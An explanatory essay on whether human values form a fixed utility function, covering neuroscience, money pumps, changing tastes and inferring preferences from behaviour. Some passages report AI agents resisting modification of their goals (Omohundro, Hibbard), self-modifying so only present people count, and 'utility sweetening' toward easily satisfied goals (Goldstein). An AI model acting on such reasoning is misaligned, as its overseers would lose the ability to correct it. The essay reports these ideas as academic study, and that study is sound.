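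The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that such utilities exist. In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), they argue that the brain may not normally compute economic value, meaning a number on a common scale for comparing options. Neurons whose activity rises with an option's value could be tracking something correlated with value, such as how much attention the option attracts. An animal could also choose well without values, either by using rules of thumb or by learning directly what to do, becoming more likely to repeat any action that turned out well.

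A 2025 finding gives this idea some support. Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues recorded dopamine in mice that were learning to respond to sounds. In one part of the brain, the signal reflected how unexpected the mouse's own action was in that situation, rather than how much reward it brought. Such a signal could strengthen a habit through repetition alone. Other dopamine signals in the same animals did reflect reward, so the mice seem to have had both kinds of teaching signal.

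Hayden and Niv could accept most of what Stauffer and colleagues found. A brain might register rewards on a scale shaped like a utility function and use those signals only to train habits, without storing a value for anything. The monkeys' neurons did respond more to cues for gambles with higher expected utility, which suggests that something in the brain predicts utility. But the experimenters recorded those responses when the monkeys weren't making choices. If Hayden and Niv are right, people could still discover what they find rewarding, but they would have no stored ranking of their options.

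### Whether genes can specify what people value

The simulated animals had ready-made signals for hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes, and their reward functions could use these directly. People also care about things they have no signal for at birth, such as honesty or their grandchildren's future. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022) that genes cannot directly make such things rewarding.

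Genes build the tongue, so they can build a circuit that responds to sugar on it. But a child has to learn what death or honesty is, and her brain stores each concept in connections that depend on her experiences. To make the thought of death unpleasant, her genes would have to wire a circuit to those connections years before they formed, without information about where they would be. Turner concludes that most human values must come from learning, guided by fairly simple inborn rewards.

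Turner and Quintin Pope describe how this might happen in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A baby drinks some juice, and the sugar triggers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before it, so the baby is more likely to reach for juice when she sees some. As she learns more about the world, this grows into a tendency to favour plans that lead to juice, which Pope and Turner call a shard. The shard steers her towards juice, which she was thinking about when the reward came, rather than towards reward itself. Other shards form around friends or toys. Different situations activate different shards, and the child follows the plan that gets the most support from them.

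Under this theory, a person can discover which experiences her brain finds rewarding, but not her values, because they did not exist until her experiences produced them. Two people with identical genes could end up with different values because they had the same experiences in a different order. The theory would also explain why someone who has never taken heroin can believe that it is extremely rewarding and still not want it. She has no shard that favours heroin, and her existing shards favour plans that it would ruin.

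One objection is that genes can use a simple cue to influence attitudes to complicated things. Children who grow up together on an Israeli kibbutz rarely marry each other, although they are not related. Many researchers think people become sexually averse to anyone they lived with in early childhood. In this way, genes could make siblings averse to each other without locating the concept of a sibling in the brain. Turner's argument allows for such shortcuts, but the more of them there are, the fewer attitudes simple rewards are needed to explain.

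The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory fits badly with twin studies, in which identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do in their political and religious attitudes. These studies show that genes affect what people come to value, but not that genes contain the values. Genes that make people tall also make them more likely to enjoy basketball, and genes that make novelty more rewarding could affect someone's politics just as indirectly. Pope and Turner's account of the baby is plausible, but its main weakness is a lack of direct evidence, since nobody has observed a shard forming in a child's brain.

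### Inborn social drives

Rewards such as sugar and warmth seem too simple to explain guilt, pride or sympathy. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks people are born with specific social drives, though he agrees that they learn their concepts from scratch. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a large part that learns, including the cortex, and a smaller part that steers it, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of the steering part, which has its own crude senses and supplies the rewards.

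To solve Turner's problem, Byrnes proposes that the steering part can train the learning part to find the right concept. Suppose the brainstem has a simple inborn detector for faces and voices. Each time the detector responds, the brainstem gives the cortex a signal to predict. As with the bell that came to predict food, the cortex gradually learns to predict this signal from subtler evidence, such as footsteps or a name on an envelope, and eventually from just thinking about someone. The steering part can then react to the prediction, so an inborn drive comes to respond to the thought of a person even though the genes don't specify where that thought is stored.

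In essays published in 2025, Byrnes describes two drives that could work like this. One makes it rewarding to think that someone we care about is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. The other makes it rewarding to think that people we admire approve of us. Because the thought alone is rewarding, a woman could feel proud of returning a lost wallet even if nobody will ever find out. If she had grown up among people who admired thrift instead of generosity, the same drive might have made her proud of what she saved. She could discover that she cares about approval, but she and the people around her would have constructed her generosity.

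Byrnes presents the details as hypotheses, and neuroscientists have not identified the circuits he proposes. His account is also flexible enough to fit many observations. A crude detector that responds to more than real people would explain people's affection for pets, dolls and film characters, but if sympathy were entirely learned, overgeneralisation could explain it too. Evidence from the brain would be a better test. If Byrnes is right, damage to particular groups of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem should weaken a person's concern for approval but not her ability to tell what other people think of her.

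## Whether a rational agent's utility function may change

If people's values develop from inborn rewards and experience, those values will keep changing as people have new experiences. A woman raised among people who admired thrift may move to a place where people admire generosity, and in time come to feel proud of what she gives away. Whether this change is irrational depends on what rationality requires of her preferences.

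### Formal and substantive rationality

Dietrich and List distinguish two senses of "rational." In the formal sense, which economists officially use, an agent is rational if her preferences and choices are consistent and she revises her beliefs properly in response to new evidence. In the substantive sense, her rationality also depends on what she prefers. Many philosophers would call someone irrational for wanting to ruin her own life, even if she pursued that goal consistently.

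Hume accepted only formal rationality. Immanuel Kant thought there were two kinds of rational requirement. Hypothetical imperatives require people to take effective means to whatever ends they have, while the categorical imperative requires that the ends themselves be ones everyone could adopt. Dietrich and List find it ironic that many economists assume rational people pursue their own interests, since that is a substantive claim about what to want.

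What counts as a mistake depends on where preferences come from. If preferences are fixed inputs, people can be mistaken only about facts or about how to get what they want, as Romeo was when he thought Juliet was dead. If people discover their preferences, they can also misjudge their own tastes. The diner who ordered her usual dish thirteen nights in a row misjudged her taste for celeriac, but she wasn't irrational.

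If people construct a preference when asked for it, they have no earlier preference to misreport. A student who chooses the safer of two bets but then puts a higher price on the riskier one still makes a formal mistake, because her answers conflict. To be consistent, she must withdraw one of them, but it can be either.

People who choose or reason their way to new ends can adopt bad ones. A cult recruit may be consistent, so anyone who thinks he has made a mistake needs a substantive standard, one that judges the ends themselves. Dietrich and List's model allows for two kinds of substantive mistake: weighing properties badly and attending to the wrong ones. An employer who attends only to race might happen to rank the best candidate first, in which case her preference would be right but held for the wrong reason.

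Evolutionary fitness is a different standard. The city dweller who eats 6.75 portions of fat when three would be best for her fitness is following a drive that no longer helps her leave descendants. That is a mistake only if she ought to care about fitness, and formal rationality doesn't require her to.

None of these mistakes is simply a change in preferences. People often argue that changing one's preferences is itself irrational because someone who does so will predictably waste money.

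### Paying to swap back and forth

Suppose a woman holds a ticket to a play on Saturday. On Monday she values going to a concert instead at $5 more than the play. On Tuesday she values the play at $5 more, and her preference keeps reversing each day. A dealer charges $2 to swap one ticket for the other. She pays him on Monday to exchange the play for the concert and on Tuesday to change back. By Thursday evening she has made four swaps, holds the ticket she started with and is $8 poorer.

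This differs from the usual money pump, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A all at once. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds the agent's preferences constant, so that their structure alone explains the loss. The ticket holder's preferences are coherent on each day, and she loses money only because they differ between days.

What her preferences are about also matters. If she wanted soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday, she would pay for two meals and enjoy both. According to a comment in the online discussion *a confusion about preference orderings*, money-pump arguments need assumptions about whether an agent cares about momentary states or whole stretches of time. The tickets matter to her only on Saturday, so she gains nothing from the swaps.

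Gustafsson requires that the victim of a money pump know in advance which offers are coming, since losing to someone who knows more doesn't show irrationality. An agent who knows this can use backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them into account now. On Monday, the ticket holder can see that if she buys the concert ticket, she will pay to change it back on Tuesday and end up with the play and $4 less. So she keeps the play and loses no money, but she gives up the concert, for which she would have paid up to $5 on Monday.

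Foresight can also lead her into a loss. Suppose she has the concert ticket on Monday, and on Tuesday the dealer will offer to exchange it for the play ticket for a $2 fee. She knows she will accept. By her Monday preferences, the exchange would leave her $7 worse off, because she likes the play $5 less and would also pay the fee. So if the dealer offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer for $4, she will agree. She ends up with the concert ticket and $4 less, although she could have kept the ticket for free by turning down both offers.

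### Plans that people later abandon

The economist Robert Strotz showed that people can face this problem even if their tastes don't change unexpectedly. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) considers someone who gives less weight to satisfactions the further in the future they are.

Suppose she has $1,900 to spend over three months, and her utility from each month is the logarithm of what she spends. Her best plan is to divide the money in proportion to the weight she gives each month. In January she gives January a weight of 1, February 0.5 and March 0.4, so she plans to spend $1,000, $500 and $400. But in February she gives February a weight of 1 and March 0.5, so she spends $600 of the remaining $900 in February and $300 in March.

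She would keep to her plan if each month of delay reduced the weight by the same proportion, as with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. February would then count twice as much as March in both January and February. Strotz calls this the harmony case. People often weigh delays differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days rather than one in 50. If she still weighs delays this way when the fiftieth day arrives, she will prefer one apple that day to two the next.

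Strotz saw nothing obviously irrational in a person's conflicting with herself over time, provided she takes the conflict into account. She can do so by precommitting, which means removing her later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz had his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would precommit more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are uncertain, they value flexibility, which they give up when they precommit, in addition to any fee they pay.

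The other strategy is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. The saver accepts that in February she will divide whatever is left two to one, and decides what to spend in January on that basis. She keeps to her plan, but by her January standards she does worse than if she could bind herself.

Peter Hammond's 1976 paper *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* examines how agents choose when their tastes will change. A naive agent follows whatever plan looks best now, while a sophisticated one allows for later changes of taste. Hammond's example is a potential addict. Before trying a drug, he would most like to take it for a while and then stop. His second choice is to abstain, and his last is to become addicted. Once he has started, he will prefer to continue. A naive agent therefore starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted,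 while a sophisticated one abstains.

The sophisticated addict does better by his initial standards, but no single ranking fits all his choices because they form a cycle. He would choose taking the drug for a while over abstaining, and abstaining over a lifelong habit. But if he had to start and could decide later whether to stop, he would end up with the habit. According to the abstract in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, Hammond proved that, under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices are coherent if and only if they coincide.

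If the saver is sophisticated, she still spends $1,000 in January, followed by $600 and $300. Someone with permanent weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 would spend the same amounts, so nobody could tell from the saver's spending that her preferences had changed. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which an unchanging utility function can represent changing tastes like these, and argues that this can make people less vulnerable to exploitation. Even so, the saver would pay something in January to hold herself to her original plan.

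### Whether the loss shows irrationality

We could describe the ticket holder as losing nothing by giving her a time-indexed utility function, which attaches dates to what she values, but this would misdescribe her. If the function valued holding the concert ticket on Mondays and the play ticket on Tuesdays, she would get something she values for each payment, and her utility function would never change. But she cares only about Saturday. A similar redescription could also be used to justify any series of swaps.

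A better fixed function would rank Saturday's shows by combining the preferences she has on different days. If Monday's and Tuesday's preferences count equally, the concert and the play tie, so she never pays $2 to exchange one for the other. She avoids the loss without paying a commitment fee. But she has to ignore a strong preference on Monday because of one she doesn't have yet.

If she does none of this and loses her $8, it isn't clear that she has been irrational. Suppose two flatmates share a ticket and take turns deciding what to do with it. One prefers the concert and the other the play, so the dealer can take their money in the same way, even though each flatmate's preferences are coherent. Strotz described a person over time in a similar way, as "an infinity of individuals".

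Wlodek Rabinowicz argues in *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* that such exploitation is possible only when an agent decides issues one at a time. Deciding everything together would prevent it, but that can be demanding and inconvenient. He therefore thinks money pumps show only that an agent who wants to decide things separately had better satisfy certain constraints. Isaac Levi, in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), goes further and argues that money pumps don't even show that cyclic preferences are irrational. If Rabinowicz is right, the ticket holder has a practical reason to coordinate her choices, just as the flatmates do, but her change of taste needn't be irrational.

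### Why a maximiser might refuse to change

Another argument for constancy is that an agent who maximises expected utility would never choose to change her utility function. Omohundro (2008) argued that artificial agents would try to protect their utility functions from modification. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved a version of this for an idealised agent that can rewrite its own program.

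At each step, Hibbard's agent chooses an action and also the policy that will make its next choice. The value of following policy π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γv(π′, ha′)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history so far, a′ and π′ are the action and next policy that π selects, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later utility. The agent averages over what it might observe after acting, then picks the action and policy with the highest value.

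An agent never switches away from a policy that makes the best available choice at every point. Switching would be strictly better only if the new policy did better than the original at some later point, which is impossible because the original already makes the best choice there.

By her ambitious standards, the lawyer who could work late or play music values an evening of work at 6 and an evening of music at 2. If she became an artist, she would play music and value each evening at 10. But Hibbard scores every future with the same u, even futures in which the agent would have different values. The lawyer therefore values an artist's evenings at only 2 each, less than the 6 she gets from working, and refuses to change.

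Hibbard assumes that γ never changes, that the agent switches only for a strict improvement, and that its environment can neither read nor alter its program. Without the last assumption, the lawyer might have a reason to change her utility function. Suppose a patron who can read minds will pay her a sum worth 5 an evening, by her present standards, if she sincerely loves music more than work. Becoming an artist is then worth 2 + 5 = 7 an evening to her, so she adopts artistic values because doing so serves her present ambitious ones.

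The assumption about γ matters because an agent like Strotz's saver would want to rewrite herself. In January she would make her February self divide the remaining money five to four. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* describes a similar case of a machine that maximises the combined preferences of whoever is alive at the time. By its present standards, it does best to modify itself so that only the people alive now will ever count. This would make its utility function stable, but it would be strange if the whole future had to suit the people who happened to be alive when it made the change.

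Hibbard's result gives a maximiser a reason not to choose a change in her utility function, but it doesn't imply that someone whose tastes change with age or experience has become irrational. It also assumes that present utility is the right standard for judging a change. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't settle whether it is, because they apply to an agent's preferences at one time. The axioms allow an agent to care now about whether her later desires will be satisfied, as Bernheim and colleagues' more flexible lawyer does.

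### Agents who are unsure of their own values

An agent who doubts her present values might welcome revising them. Hibbard describes Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal for an agent that assigns a probability to each utility function in a pool of possible ones and updates these probabilities as it observes more of the world.

Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the ambitious values are right for her and a 40% chance that the artistic ones are. For now, she values an evening of work at 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 and an evening of music at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so she plays music. If she could find out which values were right, she would work if they were the ambitious ones and play music if they were the artistic ones, for an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2.4 an evening to find out, although she may learn that she has been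 wrong to enjoy her music so much.

She wouldn't accept every revision, however. She would refuse a pill that made her certain of the artistic values, because it would give her no evidence about which values were right and, by her present estimate, would take away her chance to find out. The values she considers possible, and her view of what counts as evidence for each, also stay the same. In that sense she still has a fixed utility function, though at a more general level. Her uncertainty also makes sense only if there is something for her to be right or wrong about, such as what she would enjoy or what is worth doing.

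### Choosing on behalf of other selves

An agent can also accept changes in her values without treating the new ones as more accurate. Richard Pettigrew came to the problem of changing values while deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that adoption would probably change his own. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he proposes that a person should choose by combining the utilities of her past, present and future selves. In an essay of the same name for the blog Open for Debate (2021), he compares these selves to the members of a group, with the present self making decisions for all of them.

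One of his examples is Aneri, who has to choose between working in conservation and joining the police. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she expects that police training would make her value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

Suppose she now values the conservation job at 6 and the police job at 3, but would value the police job at 7 once she had adapted to it. Her values would stay the same if she chose conservation, so that option is worth 6 whatever the weights. If w is the weight on her present self, police work is worth 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w, so she should join the police if w is less than 0.25. If the outcomes are uncertain, she would calculate a combined utility for each outcome and then average them using her present beliefs about how likely each one is.

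Pettigrew suggests that people may give more weight to selves who resemble their present self. He also thinks they may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices they now benefit from. Adding up the utilities of different selves requires a common scale, as with the lawyer's worldviews, and Pettigrew considers several ways to construct one.

Pettigrew's proposal doesn't guarantee that an agent's utility function stays constant. Suppose the ticket holder gives 80% of the weight to her preferences on the current day and 20% to her preferences on the other day. On Monday she then prefers the concert by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = $3, and on Tuesday she prefers the play by the same amount, so she still pays $2 to swap each way. Equal weights would prevent this, but Pettigrew denies that an exploitable agent must be irrational, so he doesn't have to require them.

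Susanne Burri objects that Pettigrew's theory gives people little help with their decisions. In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), she discusses Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now but knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If each self values its favourite option at 8 and the other at 2, he should sign if his present self gets more than half the weight. But Pettigrew's account of rationality requires only that the weights add up to one, so Fernando could rationally sign or refuse.

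Pettigrew thinks Fernando can reasonably give more weight to his present self, because he is more closely connected to it psychologically. Burri replies by imagining Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same reasoning favours the portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to her later, morally better values. Burri points out that Pettigrew could add moral quality to his list of considerations. But then the decision would depend largely on judgements about which values are better, which the formal theory doesn't supply. She doubts that any decision theory can do much better.

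People can also have preferences about which values to have. Another of Pettigrew's examples is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care about it a little less. If he spends time with a more frivolous friend and comes to care less about seriousness, his present self has a reason to approve of the change, regardless of how satisfied his later self will be.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied Pettigrew's proposal to AI systems that people may want to correct. An AI that gave weight to its future utilities could accept a new goal that Hibbard's agent would refuse. However, it might also look for goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose its present function assigns 0 to doing nothing, and it gives equal weight to its present and future utilities. It could adopt a function that assigns 100 to doing nothing, and would then value doing nothing at about 50. Goldstein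 calls this utility sweetening, and one of the remedies he suggests is to penalise it.

### Gaps that later choices fill

Completeness is hard to satisfy, because an agent may not have made up her mind about every pair of options. Suppose a woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, an extra $500 a year in Lisbon would make her prefer Lisbon. If she still has no preference after the raise, her preferences are incomplete.

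Such gaps are often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. But gaps can lead to losses. If the woman has the better-paid Lisbon offer, she may exchange it for Oslo, since she prefers neither. She may then exchange Oslo for the original Lisbon offer for the same reason, which leaves her with the job she started with at $500 a year less.

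Gustafsson thinks money-pump arguments can establish that rational preferences are complete. But an agent with incomplete preferences is only permitted to make the trades that leave her worse off, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences has a reason to make every one. The agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down, but this requires her to remember her earlier choices and let them affect her later ones. Gustafsson rejects such policies because he holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options an agent can still reach.

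If she follows such a policy, her first exchange fills part of the gap. Before the exchange, we could represent her preferences with two utility functions, one that gives Oslo 3 and Lisbon 2 and another that gives Oslo 2 and Lisbon 3. She would prefer an option only when both functions ranked it higher. After she has given up the better-paid Lisbon job for Oslo, she will refuse the worse-paid Lisbon job, as if she had dropped the function that ranks Lisbon higher. She has gained a preference without reversing any she already had. Hibbard's argument gives her no reason to resist this, because her present preferences don't favour either way of filling the gap.

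If an agent finds no preference between two cities, she can fill that gap wrongly only if she already prefers one without having noticed. Otherwise she may choose either, and her decision helps to make her someone who prefers the city she chose. But a choice doesn't always create a preference. Someone forced to choose between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances may do so without ever coming to think that one outcome was better.

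### What would decide between constancy and change

Philosophers disagree about how closely a person's earlier and later selves are connected. John Rawls thought rationality requires impartial concern for all parts of one's life. Derek Parfit thought a person was more like a series of overlapping selves, connected to different degrees by memory and character. If Parfit is right, the ticket holder resembles the flatmates, and we have no more reason to call her irrational than to call them irrational.

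Even Rawls's view allows her tastes to change. She could care equally about every day of her life while preferring the concert on Monday and the play on Tuesday. If she gave equal weight to both days' preferences, she would stop paying the dealer. Only the way she takes her changing preferences into account has to stay constant.

Another disagreement is whether reasons can justify preferences in the way that evidence justifies beliefs. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician, then lost all interest in music and took up particle physics. If neither life is more worth wanting than the other, she has made no mistake. If one is, she may have improved her values or stopped valuing something important, and we can't tell which from the change alone.

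Suppose someone offers a father a pill that would make him stop caring about his daughter and feel content. He has good reason to refuse it, since he cares about her now. But if someone slips it into his drink, his new preferences may be coherent, and he may not want to change back. Anyone who thinks he is now irrational has to say that his daughter still gives him a reason to care, whatever he wants. That would be a substantive reason for him to have kept his old values, but it would equally be a reason for a father who had never cared about his daughter to start caring.

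## Whether human behaviour reveals a true utility function that machines could learn

Someone who wanted to help the father after he drank the pill would have to decide whether to follow his current wishes or his earlier ones. Most people who choose for others face a milder form of this problem. A doctor has to infer an unconscious patient's wishes from things the patient has said or done, and a machine that runs errands for someone has to infer that person's wishes in the same way. But people's choices may conflict, and some may be mistakes.

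Economists have the same problem, because they judge policies by how well those policies satisfy people's preferences. If people's answers depend on the wording of the question, an economist has to decide which answers count.

### Removing the mistakes from people's choices

One response is to treat conflicting choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and count that as what she really wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification, a term they take from Hausman. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler rely on it when they argue for "nudging" people towards the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

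Purification is sometimes uncontroversial. Some energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Since customers would rather pay less for the same energy, economists can fairly call this a mistake.

In a 1990 experiment on the endowment effect, students who already owned a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while those choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

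In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a formula for correcting such answers. Suppose an unconscious patient once said that she would rather live with a mild disability than have an operation that would cure it but carried a 1% risk of death. Let full health have a utility of 1, death 0 and the disability 0.97. The operation has an expected utility of 0.99, so by the standard theory she should want it. Her answer makes sense if she gives the 1% risk a weight of 5%, because the operation is then worth only 0.95. A doctor using the method would estimate this weight from her other answers, reset it to 1%, and go ahead with the operation she had said she didn't want.

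Infante and colleagues ask where her error was. She had just heard that the risk was 1%, so she presumably didn't believe it was 5%, even though she chose as if she did. Perhaps the difference between no risk and a small risk matters a lot to her.

They don't object to a doctor using the formula because she has to decide somehow. They call this regularisation, and compare it to an economist whose model requires one home address per worker. She assigns one to everyone, including workers with two homes or none, without claiming to have found each worker's true home.

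### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object more broadly that purification assumes a rational agent inside each person, with coherent preferences that faulty psychology prevents her from acting on. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or where it gets its preferences.

They test the idea on Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if nothing about him determines how much enjoyment is worth giving up for better health, he has no reason to prefer either, and he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever is at the front. Removing Joe's errors would then leave his choices as dependent on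 the display as before. SuperReasoner could make up a ranking for the sake of consistency, but the cafeteria could not learn from it what Joe wants.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. His critics Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Hausman had already accepted that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, which is all SuperReasoner's case requires.

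Sugden sent the critique to Daniel Kahneman in February 2015, expecting him to like it because Kahneman had criticised Plott for assuming that people are rational underneath. Kahneman replied that he disagreed. He thought people have views about the conditions in which they choose best, such as when they are calm and have time to reflect, and that they feel some of their choices fit their "true self" better than others.

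Kahneman's evidence was an informal study of two questions. People who imagine losing a theatre ticket often say they wouldn't buy another, but those who imagine losing the same amount of cash say they would still buy a ticket. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about the ticket first and then immediately about the cash, people often switched to buying. When they asked about the cash first, people said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman inferred that people saw the answer about cash as the truer one.

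Kahneman conceded that appealing to a true self doesn't always work. When people gave conflicting answers about a medical programme, depending on whether he described lives saved or lives lost, neither answer seemed truer to them, and he described them as "dumbfounded". So the true self, as he conceived it, has no complete utility function. Sugden doubted that people think in terms of a true self as often as Kahneman supposed, or that they always identify it with their calm self. This is partly a question of fact, which researchers could test by checking whether dieters name the same self as the true one before breakfast and halfway through a party.

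### Correcting beliefs but not tastes

The economist Douglas Bernheim, who helped develop the model of chosen worldviews, also doubts that true preferences exist. He thinks people mostly construct their judgements when they need them, but he argues that economists can identify people's mistakes without assuming true preferences.

In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it containing bananas, but it contains pears, and the red box contains apples. If she looked inside both, she would take the red one. Her choice was a mistake because she misunderstood her options and would choose differently if she understood them, so identifying the mistake doesn't require correcting her taste in fruit.

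Bernheim would discard choices like this one and keep the rest, even if they conflict. He counts one option as better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when both are available. Suppose she values a mug at $3 in some conditions and $5 in others, and understands her options equally well in all of them. He would conclude that the mug is worth at least $3 to her and at most $5. A machine following his rule could buy her a mug for $2 or refuse one at $6, but at $4 the rule would not determine whether to buy.

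In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden accepts Bernheim's verdict on the boxes but not his verdict on a harder case. Bernheim and two colleagues had people value the same investment described in two ways, by its final payout or by its rate of return. For example, $100 growing at 7% a year for ten years becomes about $197, but someone who doesn't understand compound interest may expect $170. If people who failed a test on compound interest valued the investment differently under the two descriptions, the researchers treated the valuation based on the stated payout as correct.

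Sugden objects that payouts and rates of return are like two languages for the same facts, and that someone with no training in finance may never have thought about the payout. He is right that a poor test score doesn't show what she was thinking when she valued the investment. But if she says she expects $170, she has made a factual error, and Bernheim's rule can deal with it.

Thoma (2020) thinks Sugden's critique of purification is powerful but that Bernheim's approach survives it. As Sugden describes her argument, the preferences that matter are those a person would reach by well-informed reasoning from their present interests. Sugden replies that a person's sense of their interests may depend on context as much as their choices do. If so, correcting the person's false beliefs would narrow down what they prefer, but not always to a single answer.

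### Working backwards from behaviour to rewards

Computer scientists have tried to automate this kind of inference. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. Inferring the reward function can be more useful than imitation. A machine that only copied a driver's turns could not navigate a new city, but one that had inferred that she wants to get home quickly and avoid tolls could plan a route there.

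The machine also needs a rule connecting rewards to behaviour. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, the most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice c proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c)

If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best option. Suppose a diner orders celeriac on 73% of evenings and turnip on 27%. The ratio is about 2.7, or roughly e¹, so β times the difference in utility is about 1. The machine can infer that she values celeriac about 1 unit more than turnip if β is 1, or about half a unit more if β is 2.

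People make similar inferences about each other. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum told 480 people about someone's choice between two bundles of goods and asked which of two new bundles that person should take. One story was about days on a beach and days on a cruise, while in others the goods were useful only together, like bicycle frames and wheels. People generally considered whether the goods had to go together, so they used what they knew about the goods as well as the choice itself.

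### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

Boltzmann rationality allows for random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. A machine that allows for these has to work out both what someone wants (her reward) and how she turns her wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this process the planner and show that behaviour alone can't separate it from the reward.

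Suppose a machine has watched a diner for so long that it can predict her perfectly. Offered celeriac or turnip, she always orders celeriac. At least three explanations fit:

| How she chooses | Reward from celeriac | Reward from turnip | Her order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Celeriac |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Celeriac |
| Pure habit: always orders celeriac | 0 | 0 | Celeriac |

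However long the menu, a diner's orders can't show whether the diner is rational or anti-rational. An anti-rational diner, who always picks the option with the lowest reward, would order exactly what a rational diner with the opposite rewards orders. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the process that turns rewards into actions).

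This is more serious than the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale, which make no difference to what a helper should do. If the diner is rational but the machine treats her as anti-rational, it will bring her turnip, and she will get −1 instead of 1. If the machine chose by coin toss, she would lose 1 unit on average under either explanation, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one.

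The anti-rational explanation sounds absurd, but a preference for simple explanations does not eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the rational explanation into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, so they are about equally simple. The explanation from pure habit is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a record of what she does.

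A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A machine that looked for the simplest explanation would therefore tend to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture and offer only informal arguments for it. Their result about reversed rewards is firmer, and holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

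Disagreements like this can arise even when no one behaves perversely. Bernheim imagines that Norman and Norma, both now economists, agree on a formula that predicts choices perfectly. Under the formula, people consider only options whose score on u passes a threshold, then take the one with the highest score on s. Norman thinks u measures how much people like an option and s measures how noticeable it is, so people settle for the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma thinks u measures how noticeable an option is and s measures how much people like it, so people take the option they like best among those they notice. Norman and Norma make the same predictions but would give a cafeteria different advice.

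### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge what others want and when they are making mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. A machine would also need some of these, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

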